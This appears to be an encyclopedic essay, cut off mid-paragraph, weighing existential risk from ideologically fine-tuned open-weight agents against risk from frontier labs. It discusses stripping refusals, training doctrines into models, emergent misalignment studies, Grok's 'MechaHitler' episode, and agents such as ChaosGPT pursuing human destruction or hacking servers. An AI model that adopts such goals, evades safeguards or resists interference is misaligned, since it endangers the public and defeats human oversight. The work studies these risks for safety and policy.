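# Existential risk from a misaligned open-source AI compared with the risk from frontier commercial labs

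## The claim and the two kinds of system it compares

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's ability to shape its own future. Most writing about it concerns the frontier labs, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable models. Some people think the greater danger comes from models that anyone can download, especially one that someone has given an ideology and left to run. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about the models and partly on which of two quite different things "misaligned open-source AI" means.

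### Weights, and who holds them

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection inside the network, and training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the outputs are right. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review guided by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Running the finished model requires only the file and suitable hardware.

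The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People usually call such models "open source", though strictly speaking this is mostly wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that open-source software comes with a permissive licence, whereas Meta attaches restrictive conditions to Llama and withholds the training code. The difference hardly matters here, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

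When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported work on biological weapons, it banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this episode with what happens when people run an open model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it. In the article, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at NYU, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it. People who run a model themselves can also retrain it. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes how a finished model behaves, and a technique called abliteration removes its tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face, the main hub for sharing models, lists more than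 8,000 under that term.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once it is released. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person will find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere.

A model by itself turns inputs into outputs. A developer can make it an "agent" by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools, so that it can plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight.

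### The claim at its strongest

No well-known author seems to have made the whole argument, though its parts have defenders. In its strongest form, the argument is about someone who takes a capable open-weight model, trains or instructs it to advance a doctrine, and releases it as an agent. A company whose product behaved like that would face lawsuits and lose customers, but this person sells nothing and so has no such commercial reason for restraint. A lab would also want to stop its system if it caught it doing serious harm, whereas this person intends the harm. The lab might not notice in time, however, and OpenAI's agents hacking into Hugging Face's servers in 2026 gives reason to doubt that it would. Finally, a lab can withdraw a closed model from everybody at once, but nobody has that control over downloaded copies of an open one.

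Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang come close to this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they argue that a single person who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, makes the point about ownership: open-weight AI is outside central control by design, so its creator cannot align it permanently, either against human misuse or against the AI itself turning on people. On commercial restraint the nearest support is a remark by Bengio and colleagues about thieves. Someone who stole a lab's weights, they note, would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that currently push frontier companies towards deploying their models safely. The same is true of an anonymous person with a downloaded model, if a less capable one. (Commercial motives also push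 the other way. Bengio and colleagues describe competitive pressure on companies to spend less on safeguards when these are slow or expensive to build.)

The argument gets its force, I'd say, from what the doctrine replaces.

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that must all be present for humans to lose control of an AI system: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In a lab, the harmful propensity would have to arise by accident, despite staff looking for it. An ideologue using an open model can try to instill that propensity on purpose and then provide the opportunity. The system would still need the capabilities, and open models still trail the best closed ones there.

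In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity", among other things. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents it as a glimpse of what more advanced rogue AIs could do, and it does show that somebody will give such an instruction. But it is an odd example of the danger from open-weight models, because only the software around the model was open source. The model itself was GPT-4, which is closed, and OpenAI could have cut off the agent's access.

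Nobody knows how many people would do this in earnest. Possible motives include malice and the belief that humans ought not to stay in control of AI. The *Overview* quotes eminent AI researchers who expect machines to surpass us and seem fairly relaxed about it, which is very different from wanting people to die. Bengio and colleagues consider it significantly uncertain how common such motives are and whether people who have them could direct future systems to undermine human control.

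### Two sects

A small sect that believes the human species ought to end could download a capable open-weight model, fine-tune it on the sect's writings until it refuses nothing, and run it as an agent with instructions to cause human extinction. If the training made the agent do exactly what the sect intended, would the agent be misaligned?

That depends on whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. By this definition, the sect's agent is aligned with the sect and misaligned with everyone else. The terms are clearer if "misalignment" refers only to a model pursuing ends its developer or operator did not intend, and "misuse" refers to people causing harm with a model that follows their instructions, as the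 sect has done.

A gentler sect might want people to leave the cities and live simply, and would be horrified by violence. Suppose its members fine-tune the same model on their own peaceful writings, and the resulting agent pursues a goal they never intended. It might treat the collapse of the power grid as progress, or it might have picked up a goal unrelated to the doctrine. This model is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and it endangers the sect's members as much as their neighbours. Researchers have seen small versions of this failure in the laboratory. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

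*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly separates deliberate misuse of AI from unintended catastrophe. In one of its scenarios, groups of people who want everyone dead rehearse a global attack with their AI systems in a simulated world. A separate category covers AI systems that kill everyone without any human intending it.

The distinction between the murderous sect and the gentle one changes the comparison with the labs. Presumably nobody running OpenAI or Google DeepMind wants extinction, so the fear about their systems is mostly a fear of misalignment. Comparing the murderous sect with a lab means comparing deliberate killers with people who might cause an accident, so the relevant questions are how many such killers there are and how good a model they can get. The gentle sect faces the same unsolved technical problem as a lab, with a worse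 model and fewer precautions, and the content of its doctrine may not matter much. Evidence about one sect may not apply to the other. For instance, the ease with which users can strip out a model's refusals is strong evidence about what the murderous sect could do, but very weak evidence about whether the gentle one would get the agent it wanted.

Misuse of an AI can also lead to loss of control over it. For example, a murderous sect might tell an agent to resist all interference. If the members later repent or the police arrest them, the agent might carry on without them.

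### How bad, and for how long

At that point the sect has lost control too. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Others use the term more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, notes that a chatbot getting past a guardrail is technically a loss of control. It also reports a scale from the research group Apollo Research, which runs from "deviation" (harm with no national-level consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain) to "strict" loss of control (maximally severe and permanent).

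Only the most severe outcomes on that scale are existential, and even those need not involve extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that if people cannot regain control, humanity might instead be locked indefinitely into a dystopia or complete marginalisation. A catastrophic risk is one of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic without being existential. The claim about ideological open-weight AI concerns existential risk, so even a sound argument that such a system could kill millions would not be enough to establish it. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

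### "Mainly a labs problem"

Many people who work on loss of control worry much less about open models than the claim would suggest. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson spent a week at Constellation, a research centre, talking to people who work on AI control, which is roughly the study of how a developer can get useful work out of a possibly misaligned model without letting it do damage. When he asked several of them whether open models were also a major source of risk, they were generally far less concerned about open models than about models inside the labs. The most common reason was that the labs' best models would stay well ahead, so any trouble would appear there first and the world would have time to react before open models caught up.

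Dickson reported this position in 2025 in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* and called it "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". His evidence is a week of conversations with people he doesn't name, and his impression is that theirs is the majority view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) shows some independent sign of the same thinking, although it sorts research topics rather than ranking dangers. It discusses open-weight models mainly in terms of misuse, and treats loss of control together with the labs' automation of their own development and oversight.

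Dickson thinks the position is wrong. His thesis is that loss of control in open models is at least as severe a global risk as loss of control inside the labs, that it is much harder to mitigate, and that it is becoming urgent. Labs and governments, he grants, will probably take at least basic precautions even in a race, whereas some of the many people building on open models will take none. He doubts that the early warning would work. A lab might not report what it saw; researchers have no agreed standard for what would count as a serious warning; other developers could go on releasing open models regardless; and governments have made no commitment to stop them. One holdout would be enough, since a single powerful open model exposes the world to roughly the same risk as a hundred. In a second post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, he adds that if we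 should be terrified of the labs' models of early 2028, we should expect the public to have their equals about a year later. (He is not an opponent of open models, which he considers an important public good.)

This claim is weaker than the one about ideology. Dickson says "equal to, or greater", and most of the operators he describes are merely careless. He discusses ideologues mainly through the example of ChaosGPT. He also argues much more fully that the risk from open models is hard to mitigate than that it is as severe as the risk from commercial labs.

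His summary of the opposing view may not be quite fair, either. He says it assumes that dangerous open models will never come out, because the labs will stop releasing them or somebody will make them stop. A control researcher who replied under the 2025 post argued instead that if the more powerful developers have models that are aligned or under control, those models can defend against misaligned ones that other people run without safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave Dickson a more dramatic version, in which an army of superintelligent systems would find and shut down a terrorist group using an open model. In this view, the labs' lead would help protect against dangerous open models as well as give warning of them, so the view could still hold if such models came out. Dickson replies in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future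 Risks of Open Models*, published in February 2026, that such protection would require something close to global surveillance, which few AI leaders will advocate openly, and that closed models are not far enough ahead to provide it in time.

The comparison therefore depends on how likely and how severe each kind of disaster is, whether a model given a doctrine ends up pursuing it, and how much anyone's intended values matter while alignment remains unsolved. It also depends on how far open models trail the labs' models, whether an open model could keep running without an operator, and who could stop it or a lab's system once something had gone wrong. Because the labs and the open-model developers learn from and compete with each other, the comparison must also account for how open release affects the danger from the labs themselves.

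## How the two risks are added up

Someone who calls open models more dangerous than the labs' models could mean that one open system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than one lab system, that all open systems together are more likely to cause one than all lab systems together, or that releasing one more open model would add more danger than releasing one more closed model. Any of these can be true while the others are false. An airliner crash kills far more people than a car crash, but cars kill far more people each year than airliners do, and one extra car hardly changes the total.

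People in this debate often answer different questions without noticing. Control researchers who think the danger lies mainly in the labs tend to be thinking of the single most capable system. Andrew Dickson worries about the total risk from the many people who will build on open models. Arguments over whether a developer should publish a particular model are usually about how much risk that release would add.

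### Marginal risk

The extra risk that a release adds, beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, is usually called marginal risk. Most later work cites the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). One of the paper's examples is that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. This adds less risk than it may seem to, because the same information is on the internet.

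Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then works out how much of this harm happens without open models and what defences already exist. Next the analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six studies incomplete. They also applied the method to two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers have long had such tools and defenders can use the new ones too. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable in their judgment, because people were already making these with open models in vast numbers and good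 defences were hard to find.

The method works best for harms that already happen, because it needs a figure for how common they are, and no such figure exists for AI takeover. Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote, and they acknowledge that the framework can't account for dangers nobody has yet thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That may be right, but the missing evidence is about something that has never happened, and the paper comes partly from Z.AI, a company that publishes open models. A finding of low marginal risk for phishing or hacking is therefore weak evidence about the existential claim.

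The answer also depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues' safety report presents marginal risk as one way for policymakers to keep the benefits of open models while managing their dangers, but it also warns that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large one. Suppose each of ten releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before. None looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but the tenth is 2.6 times as dangerous as the model before the first release.

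*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A developer may compare the model with a world that has only the technology of, say, 2023, or with a world that already contains the most dangerous models on the market. Against the second baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk rises, and developers' published safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes provisions in some policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. A single careless release could then lead several companies to lower their standards at once, and if that release is open, it also stays in the baseline permanently.

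The machine-learning researcher David Krueger rejects this way of thinking in *marginal risk is bs*, a post for his newsletter The Real AI. If a biology laboratory has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, he argues, finding a second, equally careless laboratory does not excuse the first. A reader replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence and only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then, and the first superintelligence built determines what happens to everyone. The chance of doom is about 89% with all three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. By the same calculation, a lone developer would bring the chance to 72%, so most of the risk is assigned to whichever developer the analyst counts first.

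This makes marginal risk a poor way to rank open models against the labs. If either is already likely to destroy the world, the other can add little to the total risk. The problem mostly disappears when all the risks are small, as Krueger notes in his reply, because two unlikely disasters rarely overlap and their probabilities can be added.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how the risk from one system relates to the total. Call the chance that one system causes an existential catastrophe within some fixed period r, and split it into three factors:

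r = c × g × u

Here c is the chance that the system can overcome the people and machines defending against it, g is the chance that it pursues a catastrophic goal if it can overcome them, and u is the chance that nobody stops it in time if both of those are true. The three are multiplied because a catastrophe requires all of them. The value of c depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so the same system has a lower c in a better-defended world.

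If the outcomes of n such systems are independent, the chance that none causes a catastrophe is (1 − r)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)^n. This is close to nr when nr is small.

The numbers that follow are invented to show how the sums work. Nobody has measured these quantities.

Suppose three lab systems are very capable (c = 0.10), nobody wants them to have a catastrophic goal (g = 0.05), and there is an even chance that someone stops them (u = 0.5). Each has a risk of 0.25%, and the three together have a risk of about 0.75%.

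In the open-source example, twenty systems are each run by a group that wants humanity extinct. Their models are much weaker, so c is only 0.001. The operators chose the goal, so g is 0.9. They have no wish to stop the models and the developers can't recall them, so u is also 0.9. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

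Each of the twenty open-source systems has a risk of about 0.08%, a third of a lab system's. Together they come to about 1.6%, roughly twice the labs' total, and ten of them would have been enough to exceed that total.

This sum assumes that the twenty groups' chances are independent, which is hard to believe for c. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the groups would be choosing from the same short list of downloads. Suppose they all pick the same model, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is good enough to overcome the defenders. If it is, each group has an 81% chance of success and at least one of the twenty is almost certain to succeed, but if it isn't, they all fail. Their total is therefore about 0.1%. For the labs, the same assumption gives 0.10 × (1 − 0.975^3), or about 0.73%, which is almost the same as before.

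| | Three lab systems | Twenty ideological open systems |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from one system | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Total, if all are independent | 0.75% | 1.6% |
| Total, if all on one side are capable or none is | 0.73% | 0.1% |

So the ranking reverses twice. Adding up the risk across all systems makes the ideological side the larger risk because it has more systems, but the ranking flips back if those systems share a base model, which removes most of the effect of their numbers. The ideological systems have the motive and the freedom to cause a catastrophe but lack ability. With twenty independent groups, there are twenty separate chances that one has a capable enough system, while groups that share a model have only one chance between them. The lab systems mostly lack a catastrophic goal, and in the example each lab still has its own separate risk of producing one.

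That last assumption may make the labs' total too high. Krueger points out that the developers all use similar technology, so if the methods fail for one, they may well fail for the rest. If the three labs share g as well as c, their total drops to about 0.44%, which is still more than four times the total for the twenty groups with a common model.

When all the groups share a model, their total risk can't exceed c, the 0.1% chance that the model is good enough, even if there are a thousand groups. Adding one more group barely changes the total, while a better model raises every group's chances at once, so the quality of the best open model matters much more here than the number of extremist groups. If c rose about sevenfold, to 0.73%, the twenty groups would pose as much risk as the labs.

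How much the systems share is uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to vary more in behaviour than closed ones, because people can customise them freely. Tse and colleagues stress that a large share of the applications built on open models rely on just a few of them, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in many applications at once. Fine-tuning could easily give two groups' agents different habits and goals without making either agent much more capable, although a well-funded group might also make its agent much more capable. Luck also differs between groups, since one may happen to strike when the defenders are looking elsewhere. With the other inputs unchanged, the total for the twenty groups should fall between 0.1% and 1.6%, a range that includes the labs' total.

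Correlation lowers the risk here only because one success is enough for disaster. Tse and colleagues worry about accidents in which many systems fail together, and a shared flaw raises the risk of those. It would also raise the risk of a takeover that needed thousands of agents to go wrong on the same day.

The example also describes murderous groups. If the twenty were gentle sects whose agents were no likelier than a lab's to end up with a catastrophic goal, g would be 0.05 and their total would be about 0.09%, even with independent models. (How far a developer's own values can move g is a separate dispute.)

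### Why people count actors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave two of the best-known reasons for paying attention to n, the number of actors. One of them applies even when nobody means harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody, and every member cares only about the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone and is also the most likely to be mistaken. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. An EA Forum entry on the unilateralist's curse mentions leaks about weapons technology and the introduction of rabbits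 to Australia as examples.

Suppose publishing a certain model would be very harmful, and each developer able to publish it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. With three independent developers, the chance that at least one publishes it is 14%. With twenty, it is 64%. This is the formula used above for the total risk, with each developer's chance of an honest mistake in place of the chance of a catastrophe.

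The curse describes developers deciding whether to publish weights, or the gentle sect, better than it describes people who want a massacre and have correctly worked out how to cause one. It also applies to the labs. Krueger counts between three and ten frontier developers, and any of them could wrongly decide that its next system is safe to build. Open release enlarges the group, because everyone who downloads a model can decide for themselves what to do with it.

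Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the three admit the historical record doesn't support this. People who went ahead without permission have often done a great deal of good. That is a fair reason to doubt the principle in everyday life, but the record is less reassuring about extinction, because nobody would be alive to read a record that included it.

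Bostrom's other argument, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), does involve people who want to cause harm. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly useful balls and some that do both good and harm, but it cannot put any back. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. His best-known illustration is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Almost nobody would want to, but even one person in ten million would be eight hundred people in a population of eight billion.

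An open model that let anyone destroy a city would be an example of what Bostrom describes. But his hypothesis is not quite about existential risk, because it includes devastation from which humanity might recover. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

The most damaging objection to arguments that rely on large numbers of ideologues seems to be that very few people want mass death, and fewer still could organise it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists six things that evaluators should specify about an attacker: technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. People who hate humanity and have plenty of all six must be much rarer than people who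 merely hate humanity. Models don't remove all of these obstacles. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger from them lies mostly with well-resourced actors. A skilled team could strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else, but those users would still need the hardware. If two groups rather than twenty fit the description in the worked example, their total risk is 0.16% even when they are independent, and the labs are again the larger risk. However, nobody has a good estimate of how many such ideologues there are.

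Open models add defenders as well as attackers, because hospitals, software companies and governments can run them on their own machines and adapt them to look for weaknesses. The labs' tools also help defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google agent that finds unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Zhang is less hopeful, because an attacker needs only one success while defenders have to guard against every possible attack. The exponent n in the formula represents the same problem. The balance between attack and defence also differs between fields. Bengio and colleagues mention a study that finds attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

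Better defence changes the comparison with the labs, though, only if it works better against one side than the other. A measure that halves everybody's c roughly halves both totals and leaves their ranking unchanged. In practice, the defenders' best tools will often be the labs' own models, which should be most useful against weaker open systems and least useful if the lab models are themselves misaligned. So better defence probably reduces the danger from ideologues more than the danger from the labs.

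### Expected deaths and existential risk

The ranking can change again depending on which harm people measure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ideological open systems have a 20% chance of causing a pandemic that kills fifty million people and a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction, while the labs' systems have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and no chance of causing a smaller catastrophe. With a world population of eight billion, the open systems account for about 10.8 million expected deaths and the labs for 8 million. The open systems are therefore worse by expected deaths, even though the labs pose ten times the existential risk.

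Someone who cares about existential risk will say that extinction is worse than the eight billion deaths alone, because it also prevents all future lives. A health minister might reasonably care more about the pandemic. The two could agree on every number and still disagree about which systems to restrict first. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes roughly this comparison for open release, weighing the deaths it might cause through misuse against a possible reduction in the risk of an AI takeover.

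The split is likely to arise with real systems, because c depends on the amount of harm considered. Killing a million people is far easier than killing everyone, so a weaker model could have a worrying chance of doing the first but almost no chance of doing the second. A count of expected deaths can also leave out an existential catastrophe, because AI systems could permanently take control of the world without killing anyone.

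## How a model comes to hold an ideology

In the worked example, the ideologues' agents had a 90% chance of pursuing a catastrophic goal because their operators had chosen that goal. This assumes that choosing a goal for a model is enough to make the model pursue it. People have made models talk like believers with just a few lines of text. It is much less certain that a model will then work for the cause over a long task, with other influences pulling it off course, and this depends partly on how the model acquired the doctrine.

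A model can acquire an ideology from its initial training text, later training, instructions sent with every request, or the software that runs it as an agent. Generally, an ideology introduced at an earlier stage costs more to instill and is harder to remove.

### Training data

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI systems. Text about misbehaving AI made the models more misaligned when the researchers addressed them as AI assistants, and extra text about well-behaved AI made them less so. The effect remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

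Very few ideologues could use this route. The models in the experiment were tiny compared with the leading open ones, which have hundreds of billions of weights and cost far more to train. Even developers who can afford that training have little precise control over the views a model ends up with. Elon Musk's company xAI trained its Grok 3 model from scratch on a computer that cost over a billion dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' video *MechaHitler*. Musk had complained that other developers were making AI "politically correct", but Grok 3 named him and Donald Trump as people who deserved the death penalty.

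Leaving a doctrine out of the training data doesn't protect a model for long. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole fields of science can leave a model durably ignorant of them, but filtering doesn't build lasting safeguards against simpler tendencies such as toxicity, presumably because an attitude takes much less text to teach than virology. Even if a developer removed every extremist tract before training an open model, somebody else could still train the model on them later.

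### Retraining a finished model

An ideologue without a billion dollars would fine-tune a finished model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a particularly toxic board on the forum 4chan. He then released bots on the board to see how people would react, and they made over 30,000 posts in 48 hours. Kilcher was delighted with how well the model, which he called GPT-4chan, captured the board's offensiveness and nihilism, and he put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download. People downloaded it more than a thousand times before the site blocked it, according to a report that year in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

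Not much else seems to have come of it. GPT-4chan added offensive posts to a forum already full of them. It imitated the people who wrote its training data well, but it had no goal beyond the next post and could do nothing except post. It is good evidence that one person can make an open model write like members of an extremist community, but almost no evidence about whether a model would act on what it writes.

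Fine-tuning still takes much less compute than pretraining. In several of the experiments described below, researchers used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they needed only a few thousand examples. Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through services like the one OpenAI has offered for GPT-4o, but the company can stop serving the fine-tuned model.

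People also use fine-tuning to remove an open model's refusals. Whoever runs the model can simply leave off any filters that sit outside it. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can also undo any refusals trained into the weights, so developers can only make removing them onerous. Removing refusals doesn't give the model an ideology, because a model that refuses nothing will help the police as well as the murderous sect. It takes away an obstacle to instilling a doctrine, but the sect still has to supply one.

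In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles, has a model judge answers against them, and uses the judgments as training feedback. A sect could in principle substitute its own creed for the list and use an open model as the judge. This would take more skill and computing power than fine-tuning on the sect's tracts, but the training could cover situations the tracts never mention, because the judge can apply the creed to any question the sect thinks to ask.

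However a developer trains a doctrine into a model's weights, every copy of those weights carries it, so nobody has to restate it at the start of each conversation. It isn't permanent, though. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again, which makes it easy to add a doctrine or remove one.

### A standing instruction

Anyone who runs a model can give it an ideology by writing a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that describes who the model is and how it should behave. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the ideology lasts only as long as the prompt stays in place, and users' messages can weaken its effect.

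xAI tried to correct Grok's politics this way. In February 2025 it used the system prompt to try to stop the remarks about the death penalty, which didn't work, and two days later to suppress claims that Musk spread misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in answers to questions about baseball. On 7 July the company publicly added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

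According to 80,000 Hours' reconstruction, an engineer accidentally deployed a shelved version of the prompt late that evening. By morning, Grok was making antisemitic remarks to users of the social network X and naming Hitler as the right man to deal with a woman with a Jewish-sounding name. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's text replies after about sixteen hours, still unaware that the prompt had changed.

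So a commercial lab can lose control of a model's outlook through an unintended text edit, which is evidence against the idea that only open models become ideological. However, xAI could at least turn Grok off.

But it would be a stretch to say that Grok had become a Nazi, because it praised Hitler when users baited it and called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. People shared the praise far more than the retractions. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok, which can search live posts on X, may have found screenshots of the praise and fallen further into the role, though outsiders don't know exactly how the system works. The new prompt mainly made Grok more willing to go along with people who provoked it. That willingness makes a chatbot offensive, and it would also make an agent unreliable, because people on the other side could provoke it just as easily.

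### An agent that keeps coming back to the goal

An agent program can make up for a shallow instruction by repeating it. The program sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened, carries out the step the model proposes, adds the result to the record and sends everything again. If the model strays from the goal in one round, the next round still begins with that goal.

ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity, ran on a loop of this kind. Its searches, tweets and attempts to recruit other AIs achieved nothing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* attributes this to the agent's inability to plan far ahead, hack computers or spread. That seems right, and it also means that the episode is little evidence of whether a doctrine can take hold in a model. The software supplied the goal throughout, and the model was too weak to show what it would have done with a real opportunity.

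The software for such an agent is free, and a competent programmer can set it up with an open model or, until the company notices, with a closed one. Newer research suggests that this software also affects the agent's values. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 open and closed models tasks in which two values conflicted, and judged each agent's values by what it did. Changing only the software around a model often moved its scores as much as scores differed between families of models. The direction of the change was hard to predict. For example, OpenAI's Codex software made GPT-5.4 less closed-minded but made the open model Kimi K2.5 more closed-minded.

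Dong and colleagues also tried to impose a moral outlook. They took five values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and told three agents to rank them in an order as far as possible from the agents' usual one. With an ordinary prompt, the agents put an average of 1.3 values in the right place. A random shuffle would get one right on average, so the prompt shifted some values but fell far short of installing the new order. Putting the order into a "skill", a file of instructions built into the agent program, raised the average to 3.7. This slightly overstates the effect of skills, because it uses the best of three programs for each model. With a skill, GPT-5.4 adopted the whole order and Kimi K2.5 got the top three values right.

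This lets a sect change a model more deeply than a prompt alone would, without the expense of training. Without deliberate steering, an agent seems to pick up very little of its owner's outlook. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compares what agents posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with their owners' tweets. The agents did reflect their owners' moral leanings, but the strongest correlation was 0.054, so weak that an owner's morals would be almost useless for predicting the agent's.

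### When narrow training makes a model hostile

Fine-tuning can also produce hostility that nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. The same model fine-tuned on secure code did none of this. The effect is known as emergent misalignment.

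Emergent misalignment is less common than the most quoted figures suggest. The model that Betley's team tested gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but the team had picked those questions because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences about topics such as harm, deception and power. They counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. One sentence began with a friend's betrayal. The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote that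 it would track the friend down with a gun.

GPT-4o became clearly more misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one. These results don't show that open models are safer, because GPT-4o was the only closed model in the study, and the two open models that became misaligned in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were the largest general-purpose ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect, though they had to use an outside estimate for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The content of the training data mattered at least as much. When they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 of the models they trained became misaligned, although medical advice is also much closer to the test questions than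 code is.

A larger comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), complicates the point about size. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change from the original model) to 1 (the worst possible result). They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was not scored on medical advice. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers.

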